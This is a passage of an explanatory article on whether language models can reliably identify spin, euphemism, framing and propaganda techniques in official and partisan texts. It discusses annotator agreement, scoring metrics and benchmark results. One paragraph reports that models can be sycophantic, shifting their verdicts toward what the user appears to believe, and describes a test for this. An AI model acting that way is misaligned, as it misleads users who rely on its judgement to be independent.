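# How reliable are language models as critics of political and institutional rhetoric?

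## What does it mean to expose spin, and who decides whether the critic is right?

Governments, parties and companies word their public statements to their own advantage, and critics of rhetoric try to show how. Journalists and linguists have long done this work by hand. Many people now paste a press release or speech into a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask what the spin is. Social scientists do something similar with thousands of texts and a fixed set of questions. Whether the answers deserve trust depends partly on the models and partly on an older problem, which is that careful human readers often disagree about what is wrong with such a text.

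An invented example will keep this concrete. Suppose a public agency announces job cuts as follows:

> Following a review of our operating model, 400 positions will be released by March as the agency moves to a more agile footing. Difficult choices have been made in order to protect front-line services. On compulsory redundancies, our priority is to support every colleague through this transition.

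A critic could raise at least five complaints about these three sentences, some based only on the wording and others requiring facts from outside the text.

| Complaint | What the text shows | What only outside facts can show |
|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | "Released" stands in for "cut", "more agile" for "smaller" | Whether anyone held the 400 posts (if all were vacant, the mild word is nearly accurate) |
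| Missing agent | Nobody releases the positions and nobody makes the choices | Who decided, and whether the writer knew |
| Framing | The cuts appear as a way of protecting services | Whether front-line posts are among the 400 |
| Evasion | The agency brings up forced layoffs, then talks about support | Usually the question a reporter asked; here the text happens to contain the topic |
| Omission | Nothing | Budgets, earlier promises, the union's account |

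### The words and the facts behind them

Spin here means presenting facts in a way that favours the speaker, through wording, emphasis or omission. It need not involve saying anything false. A euphemism is a milder word for something, and a dysphemism is a harsher one, such as "axed". Loaded language is a broader category, covering words that carry emotion or judgement beyond the fact they describe. Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue so that one reading of it seems natural. Researchers also have annotators mark texts for propaganda techniques, a fixed list of persuasive devices such as name-calling and appeal to fear.

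Manson (2012), in *Making Sense of Spin*, sets a stricter condition. Manson defines spin as selective claim-making with a promotional aim, where the selection may concern aspects of the situation or the choice of words, and requires that the speaker's own reading of the situation differ from the one presented. If Manson is right, nobody can establish spin from the text alone, because the text does not show what the press officer privately thinks. Perhaps the press officer sincerely finds "released" the kinder word. Others can check a critic's finding that the wording favours the agency, but a critic, human or machine, who goes on to claim that the agency is trying to mislead its staff is guessing about motive, beyond what the evidence supports.

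Of the five complaints, the missing agent is the most mechanical to check, and fairly ordinary software can find it. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) searched the captions of US television news from 2013 to 2019 for four constructions that blur who did what: the passive, the passive with no agent ("a man was killed"), the action turned into a noun ("officer-involved shooting"), and the verb that needs no cause ("a man died"). At least one appeared in 35.6% of stories about killings by police, compared with 28.8% of stories about killings by civilians. The researchers had to limit the comparison to stories that identify a suspect, because a reporter who does not know who fired cannot name the person. The same issue arises with the agency's statement. "Difficult choices have been made" clearly leaves out who made the choices, but whether the omission hides somebody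 depends on who made them and what the writer knew.

Such gaps affect readers. In an experiment with 2,402 participants, Moreno-Medina and colleagues found that people held a police officer less responsible for a killing when the account was less clear about the officer's role. The effect was clearest when the account did not mention the victim having a weapon. They also compared six police departments' reports on their own shootings with news coverage, and found that the more a department's report obscured who fired, the more the coverage did too.

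Euphemism has a comparable effect, with little risk to the speaker. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022) replaced terms like "torture" with terms like "enhanced interrogation". Participants judged the same act more favourably, though the effect shrank when the description gave more detail. They regarded both versions as largely truthful and quite unlike lies. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2025) reports that softer labels also made bribery and fraud seem less severe, across studies with 3,081 people in all. So a fact-checker who looks only for false sentences would find nothing wrong with the agency's statement.

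Spin is hardest to expose when it works by omission. In *In Plain Sight*, Fan, White and colleagues (2019) separated lexical bias, which lies in the wording, from informational bias, which lies in the choice of facts. They marked 1,727 biased passages in 300 news articles and found informational bias more often than lexical. They did not study official statements, but an agency writing about itself has at least as much freedom as a journalist to leave facts out.

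One way to detect an omission is to compare accounts of the same event. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, a study of systems that answer questions from news articles, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) took left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event, had a model answer the same question from each article separately, and broke the answers into single facts. A fact that appeared in one answer and had no counterpart in the others counted as an omission from those others. A model given only the agency's three sentences has nothing to compare them with. It can list what such statements tend to leave out, and the list may be useful as questions for the agency, but the model has no fuller account to show that the agency left those things out.

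### Scoring a critic

Annotation means assigning labels to texts by stated rules, and either people or a model can do it. Researchers usually test a model by scoring its labels against human ones, called reference labels.

Suppose a panel goes through 100 phrases from agency statements and marks ten of them as euphemisms. A model flags eight phrases, and six of these are among the panel's ten. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are right, is 6/8 or 0.75. Its recall, the share of true items that it flagged, is 6/10 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

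F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a critic can't score well by flagging everything. A model that flagged all 100 phrases would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.10, and an F1 of only 0.18.

Agreement between two annotators needs a different measure. Say that two people each mark 10 of 100 sentences as spin and that they coincide on five. They both leave 85 sentences unmarked, so they agree on 90 out of 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who marked 10% of the sentences at random would already agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Chance-corrected agreement measures how much of the remaining room the annotators fill:

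kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

This is Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha, which also works with more than two annotators, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Its value here is almost the same. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

The correction makes a large difference. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, re-ran text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. In a task about commercial issues, where few texts fitted the label, three human coders agreed on 90% of their judgements on average, but alpha was 0.37.

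A paired-text test compares a model's verdicts on two inputs that differ in one element, such as the speaker's party. For example, a tester could attribute each of 50 statements first to a minister of party A, then to a minister of party B. Suppose the model finds spin in 30 of the A versions and 22 of the B versions, and that of the 12 statements whose verdict changes, ten are judged spin only in the A version and two only in the B version. Random variation would produce about as many changes in each direction, so a ten-to-two split suggests that the party label affected the verdicts. Running the identical text twice shows how much random variation to expect.

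The design is attractive because it needs no answer key, but without one it cannot show which of two conflicting verdicts was right.

### Four separate demands

Calling a model a reliable critic can mean any of four things. Accuracy means that its verdicts are right. Consistency means that the same text gets the same verdict across runs, prompts, languages and models. Calibration means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right (researchers summarise the mismatch as calibration error). Even-handedness means that the model applies the same standard to speakers from different parties or countries.

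A critic can do well on one of accuracy, consistency, even-handedness and calibration while doing badly on another. A critic that answers "spin" to every text is consistent and even-handed but useless. One that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is well calibrated but wrong 40% of the time. An accurate critic can also be inconsistent. A model can be right on 80 of 100 statements in each of two runs and still reverse its verdict on 40 of them, if its 20 mistakes fall on different statements each time.

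A critic can be accurate, consistent and well calibrated without being even-handed. Suppose it judges 100 statements from each of two parties, and exactly half of each set contains spin. It judges 85 of each party's statements correctly, gives the same answers every time, and reports 85% confidence throughout. But its 15 mistakes about party A are all false accusations, and its 15 mistakes about party B are all missed spin, so it accuses A in 65 cases and B in 35. Checking accuracy separately for each party would not reveal this bias, because both scores would be 85%.

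Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tests for a related fault by sending a model requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and comparing the responses. Unlike the ministers example, which varies the speaker, this test varies the user's perspective. The difference matters because models can be sycophantic, shifting their answers towards what the user appears to believe or want. A model could treat both ministers alike and still blame whomever each user wanted it to blame.

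### People disagree about the answer key

Measuring accuracy or calibration requires a right answer, and nobody has one for spin. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic concedes that people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it. Researchers resort to asking people, who disagree with one another.

Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, had three researchers experienced in this work mark biased words in short news statements on abortion and on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.47, rising to 0.61 for the two most experienced. All three marked 119 words, and another 97 that only two had marked went to discussion. In a passage about the US midterm elections, all three marked "Team Blue made a risky bet". Only two marked "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling"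 (of the economy), and only the third marked "on abortion rights". None of these choices looks careless. A legal triumph may be a loaded phrase or a fair description of how a movement sees its own victory.

Earlier figures for agreement between annotators are lower. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022), eight expert annotators who judged 1,700 news sentences reached an alpha of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for an earlier crowdsourced set. Agreement was higher in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), where three researchers labelled bias in news about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and reached a kappa of 0.65 to 0.68. They worked from written guidelines and met every week to settle borderline cases. The meetings probably helped, since people who resolve disputes together tend to judge later texts alike.

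To measure agreement on biased selection of facts, Lai and colleagues had five annotators judge whether including each of 594 facts could sway a reader, given what the other accounts contained. They report a kappa of 0.46, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 73%. This version of kappa assumes 50% agreement by chance on a yes-or-no question. But about 74% of the votes were "no", so annotators voting at random in those proportions would agree about 62% of the time. Versions of the measure that allow for this give 0.29 on the same votes. Lai and colleagues publish both figures and prefer the higher one because "yes" votes were so rare. Either choice is defensible, but their alpha of 0.295 is the appropriate figure to compare with Hinterreiter's alpha of 0.47.

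In the same project, when two annotators only had to decide whether a fact also appeared in another account, they agreed 83.5% of the time, a kappa of 0.67 on the more generous version. People can largely agree on what an account leaves out, but they agree much less on whether the omission matters.

For political texts more broadly, how much coders agree depends heavily on what they are asked to identify. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students in political science reached an alpha of 0.87 on negative campaigning, 0.46 on moral rhetoric, and −0.02 on emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. They had no training round and did not discuss hard cases, so a practised team would probably agree more.

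### Where the disagreement comes from

Annotators can disagree for several reasons, which Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. In their basic model, a label is the true value plus error from three sources: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing mistakes. In the agency's statement, "released" is a difficult item if the posts might have been vacant. An annotator who distrusts all management prose will mark it every time, while a tired one may miss it one day and catch it another. Adding annotators will average out the passing mistakes but won't remove a tendency the whole panel shares. A second version of the model covers tasks where no single true label exists and each annotator has their own. Chew and colleagues tested the model on judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and judgements of spin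 seem at least as likely to need the second version.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, asked which of these predicts whether a model will agree with a given human. They had three models label comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, with three prompts each, and compared 75,223 model labels with those of individual annotators. For each text they computed label entropy, which measures how evenly people split. With two possible labels, it is 0 when everyone agrees, about 0.72 when five people split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

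The model matched individual annotators less often when they disagreed more about a text. This disagreement, measured as label entropy, was by far the strongest predictor of whether the model matched an annotator. The annotators' gender, race and education mattered little. The estimated probabilities of the model agreeing with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, and the group it agreed with more often changed from dataset to dataset.

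Part of this is arithmetic, as Brown and colleagues point out. If five people split three to two, no answer can match more than three of them. But models also disagree with one another more on the texts that divide people, which the arithmetic doesn't explain. Nakamura and colleagues measured the spread of verdicts across 13 models on a scale from 0 (all alike) to 0.5 (evenly split). In the tasks with higher human agreement, the spread averaged 0.075 on texts where the three human coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they disagreed. Something about the texts that divided the coders, or about the instructions for labelling them, makes them hard for both people and models.

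The result on demographics carries over to spin less well. The study covered offensiveness rather than spin, used three models that are now old, and left out the annotator's politics, the characteristic that matters most here. Hinterreiter's experiment, which did include politics, had 214 American readers mark biased words for themselves. Both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased words from neutral ones in statements that matched their own leaning. Measured against the experts, the readers' overall precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.32, so most of the words they marked were biased, but they missed about two thirds of the biased words. A panel drawn from one political camp could therefore produce consistent labels while making the same mistakes on statements it agrees with.

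### What a score can mean

Suppose readers are unanimous on half the statements in a test and split 60 to 40 on the other half. A critic that always gives the majority's answer will match a randomly chosen reader 100% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, for an overall score of 80%, the highest any critic can achieve. A model that scores 78% is only two points below the maximum, although its score looks mediocre.

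Several researchers treat human disagreement as a ceiling on performance. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) describes human annotation as a clear upper bound on performance in judging political arguments. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses disagreement about emotion labels to calculate a limit on accuracy, and warns that the limit depends on how it is estimated when each text has only a few annotators.

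The ceiling applies only to matching individuals, however. Reference labels are usually majority votes, and a model can match the majority more closely than any one panel member does. In the study by Lai and colleagues, a single annotator predicted the verdict of the other four with a kappa of 0.35, while their automatic detector matched the panel's verdict at 0.45. They call the human figure a reference point for difficulty and say explicitly that it is not a ceiling, which seems right. They built the detector to estimate how such a panel would vote and gave it examples of the panel's actual votes, so its higher score doesn't show that it understands bias better than people do.

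A mismatch between a model's answer and the human label can also have several explanations. Nakamura and colleagues list three: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the rule allow both readings. In their seven higher-agreement tasks, the humans' average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. They conclude that recent models and attentive people are equivalent for this purpose. These results are good evidence that the models apply a written rule about as dependably as a careful but untrained coder. They are weaker evidence that the verdicts are true, because models and coders could share a misreading, which would raise their agreement.

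*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* reports that dropping disputed texts markedly improves scores. But this also makes the test easier by removing the texts where a critic would be most useful, since few people need help with a statement that everyone already reads the same way.

Asking a clearer question is more promising. One of the 14 tasks was to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and human agreement on it was about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement rose to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well, though two small older ones got worse. Much of the original disagreement had come from the instructions. For the agency's statement, this favours asking "does the text name who made the decision?" over "is this spin?". But a question can be made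 too narrow. A rule that flags every passive verb without an agent would bring annotators close to perfect agreement, but it would count "the bridge was built in 1962" as spin along with "difficult choices have been made".

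## How accurately do models find propaganda techniques?

Propaganda detection divides the broad question of spin into narrower ones more than any other part of the field does, because annotators mark each phrase that uses a technique from a given list. Tests that compare models' answers with these annotations are the largest body of evidence on how well models criticise rhetoric. Most of these tests use partisan news, though, which differs from official statements.

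### The list and the corpus

Much of this work is based on one collection of annotated news articles. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes the collection in its overview of a shared task, a contest in which teams build systems for the same data. The corpus holds 536 articles from mid-2017 to early 2019, taken from 13 outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check classes as propagandistic and 36 that it does not. Six professional annotators marked 8,981 phrases, choosing from 18 propaganda techniques. Two of them read each article separately and then met a third person to settle doubtful cases.

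| Technique | What the writer does |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | Uses words with a strong emotional charge |
| Name-calling or labelling | Gives the target a label the audience hates or admires |
| Repetition | Repeats a message until people accept it |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes something seem bigger or smaller than it is |
| Doubt | Questions someone's credibility |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Stirs up anxiety about the alternative |
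| Flag-waving | Plays on national or group feeling |
| Causal oversimplification | Names one cause where there are several |
| Slogans | Uses a brief, striking phrase |
| Appeal to authority | Rests a claim only on who supports it |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presents two options as the only ones |
| Thought-terminating cliché | Closes off discussion with a stock phrase |
| Whataboutism | Answers criticism with a charge of hypocrisy |
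| Straw man | Refutes a distorted version of the opposing view |
| Red herring | Brings in something irrelevant |
| Bandwagon | Urges people to join in because everyone else does |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Links an idea to a group the audience hates |
| Obfuscation, vagueness, confusion | Leaves the meaning unclear on purpose |

For the contest, the organisers cut the list to 14. They merged whataboutism, straw man and red herring into one class, and bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum into another, because each was rare. They dropped obfuscation, which was also rare but didn't fit with any other technique. From the start they had also left out techniques that a reader can't judge from the text alone, such as card stacking, the one-sided selection of facts, which can be established only by comparing several sources. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover vagueness or one-sided selection, which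 are probably the two devices that matter most in official statements.

### Article, sentence or exact phrase

Testers can set the task at three levels of detail. For a whole article, the model lists the techniques used in it. For a sentence, the model decides whether it contains a technique, or which one. At the finest level, the model identifies the exact words that use a technique, known as a span, and usually names the technique as well.

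Suppose annotators marked "more agile footing" in the agency's statement as loaded language, and a model returned only "agile". Sentence-level scoring would count the model as correct. Span scoring gives partial credit based on how many characters overlap. All five of the model's characters lie within the annotators' 18, so precision is 1, recall is 5/18 or 0.28, and F1 is 0.43. If the model had returned the right words but called them a slogan, a scoring rule that also requires the right technique would give it no credit.

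In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained classifiers on the same corpus to detect six common techniques. These classifiers are smaller language models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples, to do one job. F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.82 when the classifiers labelled sentences instead of phrases. The researchers also rebalanced the training data and trained a separate classifier for each technique, but most of the gain presumably came from labelling sentences, which is an easier task.

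The 2020 contest split the finest level into two tasks. In the first, systems had to find the phrases without naming the technique, and the best reached an F1 of 0.52. In the second, systems were given the phrases and had to name the technique, and the best reached 0.62. That system scored 0.77 on loaded language and 0.08 on the merged bandwagon class. All the leading systems were fine-tuned classifiers. No team had to find the phrases and name their techniques in a single step, which is what people ask a chatbot to do when they paste in a speech.

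### What chat models score

Jose and Greenstadt (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, tested models on the combined task. They gave early-2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the definition of one technique at a time and asked for every phrase that used it. They covered six techniques and tried five prompt styles. GPT-4 had the best average F1, at 0.16. They compared this with 0.67 for RoBERTa-CRF, the classifier that had won the naming half of the 2020 contest. RoBERTa-CRF beat every chat model on every technique.

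The true gap is probably much smaller. The RoBERTa-CRF team came second in the other half of the contest, where its system only had to find the phrases, with an F1 of 0.49. It is hard to see how the same system could score 0.67 at both finding and naming them, so that figure looks like a score for naming phrases that had already been found. Jose and Greenstadt also report a fairer comparison, an earlier purpose-trained model that had to find the phrases itself and averaged 0.14. By that comparison, chat models and a trained model were about equally bad at the full task in early 2024.

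Two years later, chat models and fine-tuned classifiers scored about the same on an easier version of the task. In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) gave 17 chat models whole articles from the SemEval corpus and asked which of the 14 techniques were present. Gemini Flash 2.5 scored highest, with an F1 of 0.636, and their best fine-tuned classifier, a version of DeBERTa, reached 0.632. They present both as improvements on the contest's 0.62, but the scores aren't comparable with the contest's because it supplied the phrases to be labelled, while they supplied whole articles.

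The scores vary a great deal by technique.

| Technique | Exact phrases, best chat model (Jose and Greenstadt) | Whole articles, Gemini Flash 2.5 (Creanga and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Name-calling | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Flag-waving | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Doubt | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | not tested | 0.29 |
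| Thought-terminating cliché | not tested | 0.24 |
| Bandwagon | not tested | 0.18 |

Loaded language and name-calling have the highest scores in both columns. A single word is often enough to identify them, whereas recognizing a black-and-white fallacy requires following the argument and thinking of a third option. But the 0.94 for loaded language is less impressive than it looks, because the technique is so common. Jose and colleagues count at least one technique in 357 of the 370 articles they used from the corpus, and loaded language is by far the most frequent. If nine in ten articles contain it, a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.95. Common techniques also raise Gemini's overall score, which falls from 0.64 to 0.52 when all 14 techniques have equal weight.

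All of these chat models are now old. The newest, Gemini Flash 2.5, dates from 2025, and the Claude models are from the Claude 3 generation. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested two somewhat newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on English and Arabic news sentences and social media posts, using a list of 23 techniques. Stronger models now exist, so these figures probably underestimate what the best systems can do today. The English results are below, with ranges where two styles of prompt gave different scores.

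| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Small model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain any technique? | 0.66 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.74 |
| Which techniques? | 0.25–0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Which exact phrases, with technique? | 0.18–0.20 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.24 |

The first row averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", and a coin toss would score 0.47. GPT-5 and Gemini clearly beat chance on the simplest question but were far from reliable. An untuned model with only 7 billion parameters scored higher than both, at 0.68, but it got a separate prompt for each question, while the large models had to answer all the questions in one reply. Given the combined prompt, the small model fell to about 0.6. GPT-5 and Gemini might therefore have done better with separate prompts.

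At the finest level, labelled phrases, scores on the same Arabic test rose from 0.12 with GPT-4 to between 0.18 and 0.22 with GPT-5. Scores remain low even after training. In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) fine-tuned a mid-sized model, Mistral Small 3.2, which scored 0.24 for labelled phrases on the SemEval corpus and 0.41 on Indian news. On the Indian articles, human annotators scored against one another averaged 0.63 on an overlap-based F1, though that sample was small (20 articles) and deliberately hard. This suggests that no one can reach a score of 1 on this task, but also that the models do much worse than people.

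### Why so many flags are wrong

Gemini Flash 2.5 found 78% of the techniques that annotators had recorded in the articles (its recall), and 54% of what it flagged matched the annotators' labels (its precision). The five chat models with the highest F1 in the comparison by Creanga and colleagues all had higher recall than precision. Some older models had higher precision than recall, including Claude 3 Opus, with 64% precision and 41% recall.

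Asking for explanations can make the over-flagging worse. When the prompt also required a reason for each technique, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 71% to 95%, but its precision fell from 54% to 37%. The requirement may lead the model to flag more techniques because a plausible case for "doubt" or "exaggeration" is easy to write about almost any news article. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 raised its precision from 60% to 72% and its recall from 33% to 45%, though it still missed more than half of the techniques.

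Precision also depends on something outside the model, namely how common the techniques are in the texts it reads. Take a critic with a recall of 0.78, like Gemini's, and assume that it wrongly flags 20% of the sentences that contain no technique. If *b* is the share of sentences that do contain one, then

precision = 0.78*b* / (0.78*b* + 0.20(1 − *b*))

For 1,000 sentences this gives:

| Sentences with a technique | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | F1 |
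|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 390 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 312 | 120 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 28% | 218 | 144 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 39 | 190 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The critic is equally skilled in every row, but its precision falls as techniques become rarer. About seven in ten of its flags are correct on a partisan speech, while five in six are wrong on a sober report where one sentence in twenty contains a technique. To keep a precision of 0.72 on that report, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 1.6%. Kmainasi and colleagues, whose English data match the third row's 28% rate, recommend using such models only to support trained human reviewers. In the last row, the reviewer would discard 190 flags and keep 39.

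By the same arithmetic, a model that recognised bandwagon and loaded language equally well would still get a far lower F1 on bandwagon, because bandwagon is much rarer. Some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.18 therefore reflects frequency, but the published scores don't show how much. The cause hardly matters to a user, because a flag for a rare technique is more likely to be wrong either way.

### Model errors or gaps in the labels?

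A model's flag counts as wrong when no annotator marked the phrase, but annotators miss some phrases. According to Jose and colleagues, the SemEval annotators' agreement on phrases and techniques was only 0.24 to 0.28 before they met to compare notes. These are gamma scores, which correct for chance agreement and account for where a phrase begins and ends. Often one annotator had missed a phrase and accepted it once the other pointed it out. Jose and Greenstadt therefore ask whether chat models are finding real instances that both annotators missed, but leave checking this to later work.

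Judging by the paper's figures, cases the annotators missed probably account for some of the apparent false alarms on obvious techniques, such as name-calling, but few of those on vaguer ones, such as exaggeration and minimisation. On exaggeration and minimisation, GPT-4 with a plain prompt had a recall of 0.53 and a precision of 0.04, or about twelve wrong flags for every instance the annotators had marked. If all those flags were in fact correct, two trained readers and a third person in discussion would have missed twelve cases out of thirteen, which seems unlikely. For name-calling, the same calculation gives about 1.4 wrong flags per marked instance, and missed cases could explain a fair share of them.

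The content of the false alarms also suggests that the errors come from the models. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) examined the mistakes of four small and mid-sized models on tweets about the war in Ukraine. Before fine-tuning, the models tended to label neutral reports as propaganda when they contained words like "Nazi" or "genocide". Fine-tuning on just 210 labelled tweets sharply reduced these errors, and most of the remaining false alarms were on highly polarised tweets, which people might well disagree about too.

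The classifiers that Jose and colleagues trained made similar mistakes. They flagged a sentence reporting that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless", although the writer was only quoting the insult, and the word "languishing" in a report on sugar prices. Few readers would call these propaganda on a second look. The models in both studies are much weaker than current chat models, which may well be better at telling a quoted insult from the writer's own.

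The quality of the human labels somewhat affects how accurate models appear. Stähelin and colleagues scored their models on two sets of categories. Human annotators agreed more on the first set (a kappa of 0.59) than on the second (0.31). With every category weighted equally, the models also did better on the first set in 15 of 16 combinations of model, training and prompt. Where people can't apply a category consistently, part of what looks like model error is noise in the labels.

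### From partisan news to official prose

None of this evidence comes from press releases or agency reports. The nearest substitutes are parliamentary debates and diplomats' tweets, and neither is very neutral in tone. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), native speakers annotated debates in the Bulgarian and Polish parliaments and found at least one technique in 50% and 46% of sentences, respectively. Such debates, in which politicians attack each other, are at the top of the base-rate table. A notice about an operating model is presumably much nearer the bottom, though these studies give no figure for such texts.

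Piskorski and colleagues asked five chat models, none newer than GPT-4.1 mini, whether each sentence used one of six broad strategies. F1 scores in the two parliaments ranged from 0.40 to 0.56 for manipulative wording and attacks on reputation, but from 0.08 to 0.28 for distraction, which covers whataboutism, straw men and red herrings. Annotators also found distraction hard to identify, because a reader has to remember what the argument was about before someone changed the subject.

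Their list also restores obfuscation, which the SemEval organisers had dropped. They write that spotting it means noticing a lack of clarity, whereas other techniques leave something visible in the text. Their fine-tuned classifiers scored 0.08 on it in Bulgarian and zero in Polish. These figures are unreliable because they rest on only 15 and 11 test sentences, but they give no reason to expect that a model trained on such data would catch bureaucratic vagueness.

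Another shared task, DIPROMATS, covers diplomatic messages. DIPROMATS 2024's *Task 1 Data* consist of English and Spanish tweets posted between January 2020 and March 2021 by government accounts, embassies and ambassadors of China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. ODESIA's *DIPROMATS 2024* lists a best score of 0.66 for detecting whether a tweet contains propaganda and 0.48 for identifying which of seven techniques it uses. Both scores use a measure called ICM, so they can't be compared with the F1 scores above, but they show the same drop from a yes-or-no question to a more detailed one.

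If charged words set off most false alarms, flatter prose should produce fewer, and the 20% assumed above would be too high. But phrases that public bodies use constantly can also cause false alarms. The classifiers of Jose and colleagues reacted to phrases such as "our community" and "our state" whatever the context, and flagged a message of prayer for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving. Recall would probably fall, because a press office that avoids insults and slogans leaves mainly the subtle devices to find. A user who asks what the spin is, and so assumes there is some, may increase false alarms again.

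A model could reproduce the SemEval labels perfectly and still miss most of what a critic would want to say about the agency's three-sentence statement on job cuts. "Released" might count as minimisation. The shift from compulsory redundancies to supporting colleagues could count as a red herring, which belongs to a merged class where Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 0.43 even on whole articles. The organisers dropped obfuscation, which would have covered "Difficult choices have been made", and ruled out card stacking, which would have covered the missing budget figures.

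## Do models notice euphemism and framing?

Vagueness and one-sided selection, which the propaganda corpora leave out, are central concerns of critical discourse analysis, the study of how texts serve or challenge power. The linguist Teun van Dijk, whose work on news is a common starting point, distinguishes three levels of a text. The macrostructure is the overall meaning, made up of the main topics and their relative importance. The superstructure is the genre's conventional layout, which in news means headline, lead, main event, background, reactions and comment. The microstructure is the word choice and sentence structure. In the agency's statement on job cuts, the theme of a reform that protects services belongs to the macrostructure, and the word "released" belongs to the microstructure.

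Cristiano and Giovannetti (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Support Critical Discourse Analysis?*, turned these levels into eight multiple-choice questions. They asked GPT-4o and Llama-4 Maverick the questions about thirty opinion articles from *The Jerusalem Post*, *The Electronic Intifada* and *The Washington Post* on the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and its aftermath. Three people with experience of discourse analysis answered the same questions without seeing the outlets' names, and their majority answer was the reference label. The table shows the share of articles on which each model matched that label. The human column, based on the published agreement figures, shows the same share for an average rater.

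| Level | Question | Average rater | GPT-4o | Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macrostructure | How much of the article describes the attack? | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Macrostructure | Is the description positive, negative or neutral? | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Macrostructure | Who is the main agent? | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Macrostructure | Who is the target? | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Superstructure | Does the headline inform, persuade or stir emotion? | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
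| Microstructure | How many negatively loaded terms? | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Microstructure | How many euphemisms? | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Microstructure | Which group does the article dehumanise? | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Cristiano and Giovannetti conclude that the models do well on large-scale structure and have trouble with euphemism. GPT-4o's scores support the first claim better than the second. On euphemisms, it matched the majority of raters in 20 of the 30 articles, while the average rater did so in 23. This three-article difference is weak evidence, and the raters had an advantage because each rater's own vote counted toward the majority. The raters also hardly agreed with each other about euphemisms, with a kappa of 0.145 and the same answer from all three for only nine articles.

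The question's format adds to the doubt, because raters and models chose between no euphemisms, one to ten, and more than ten. Wrongly flagging one phrase is enough to move an article out of the lowest band. A model can also choose the right band after picking out entirely the wrong phrases.

The models' actual mistakes are better evidence of a weakness. Both listed "carnage", "mass slaughter" and "terrible blow" as euphemisms for the attack. "Terrible blow" is perhaps debatable, but "carnage" is blunt. The models seem to have labelled words as euphemisms because they were emotionally charged, whether or not they softened anything. They made a similar mistake when they counted phrases such as "Zionist aggression" as dehumanisation. They also attributed quoted insults to the article's author until the prompt told them to consider the writer's own opinion.

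### Judging a phrase and finding one

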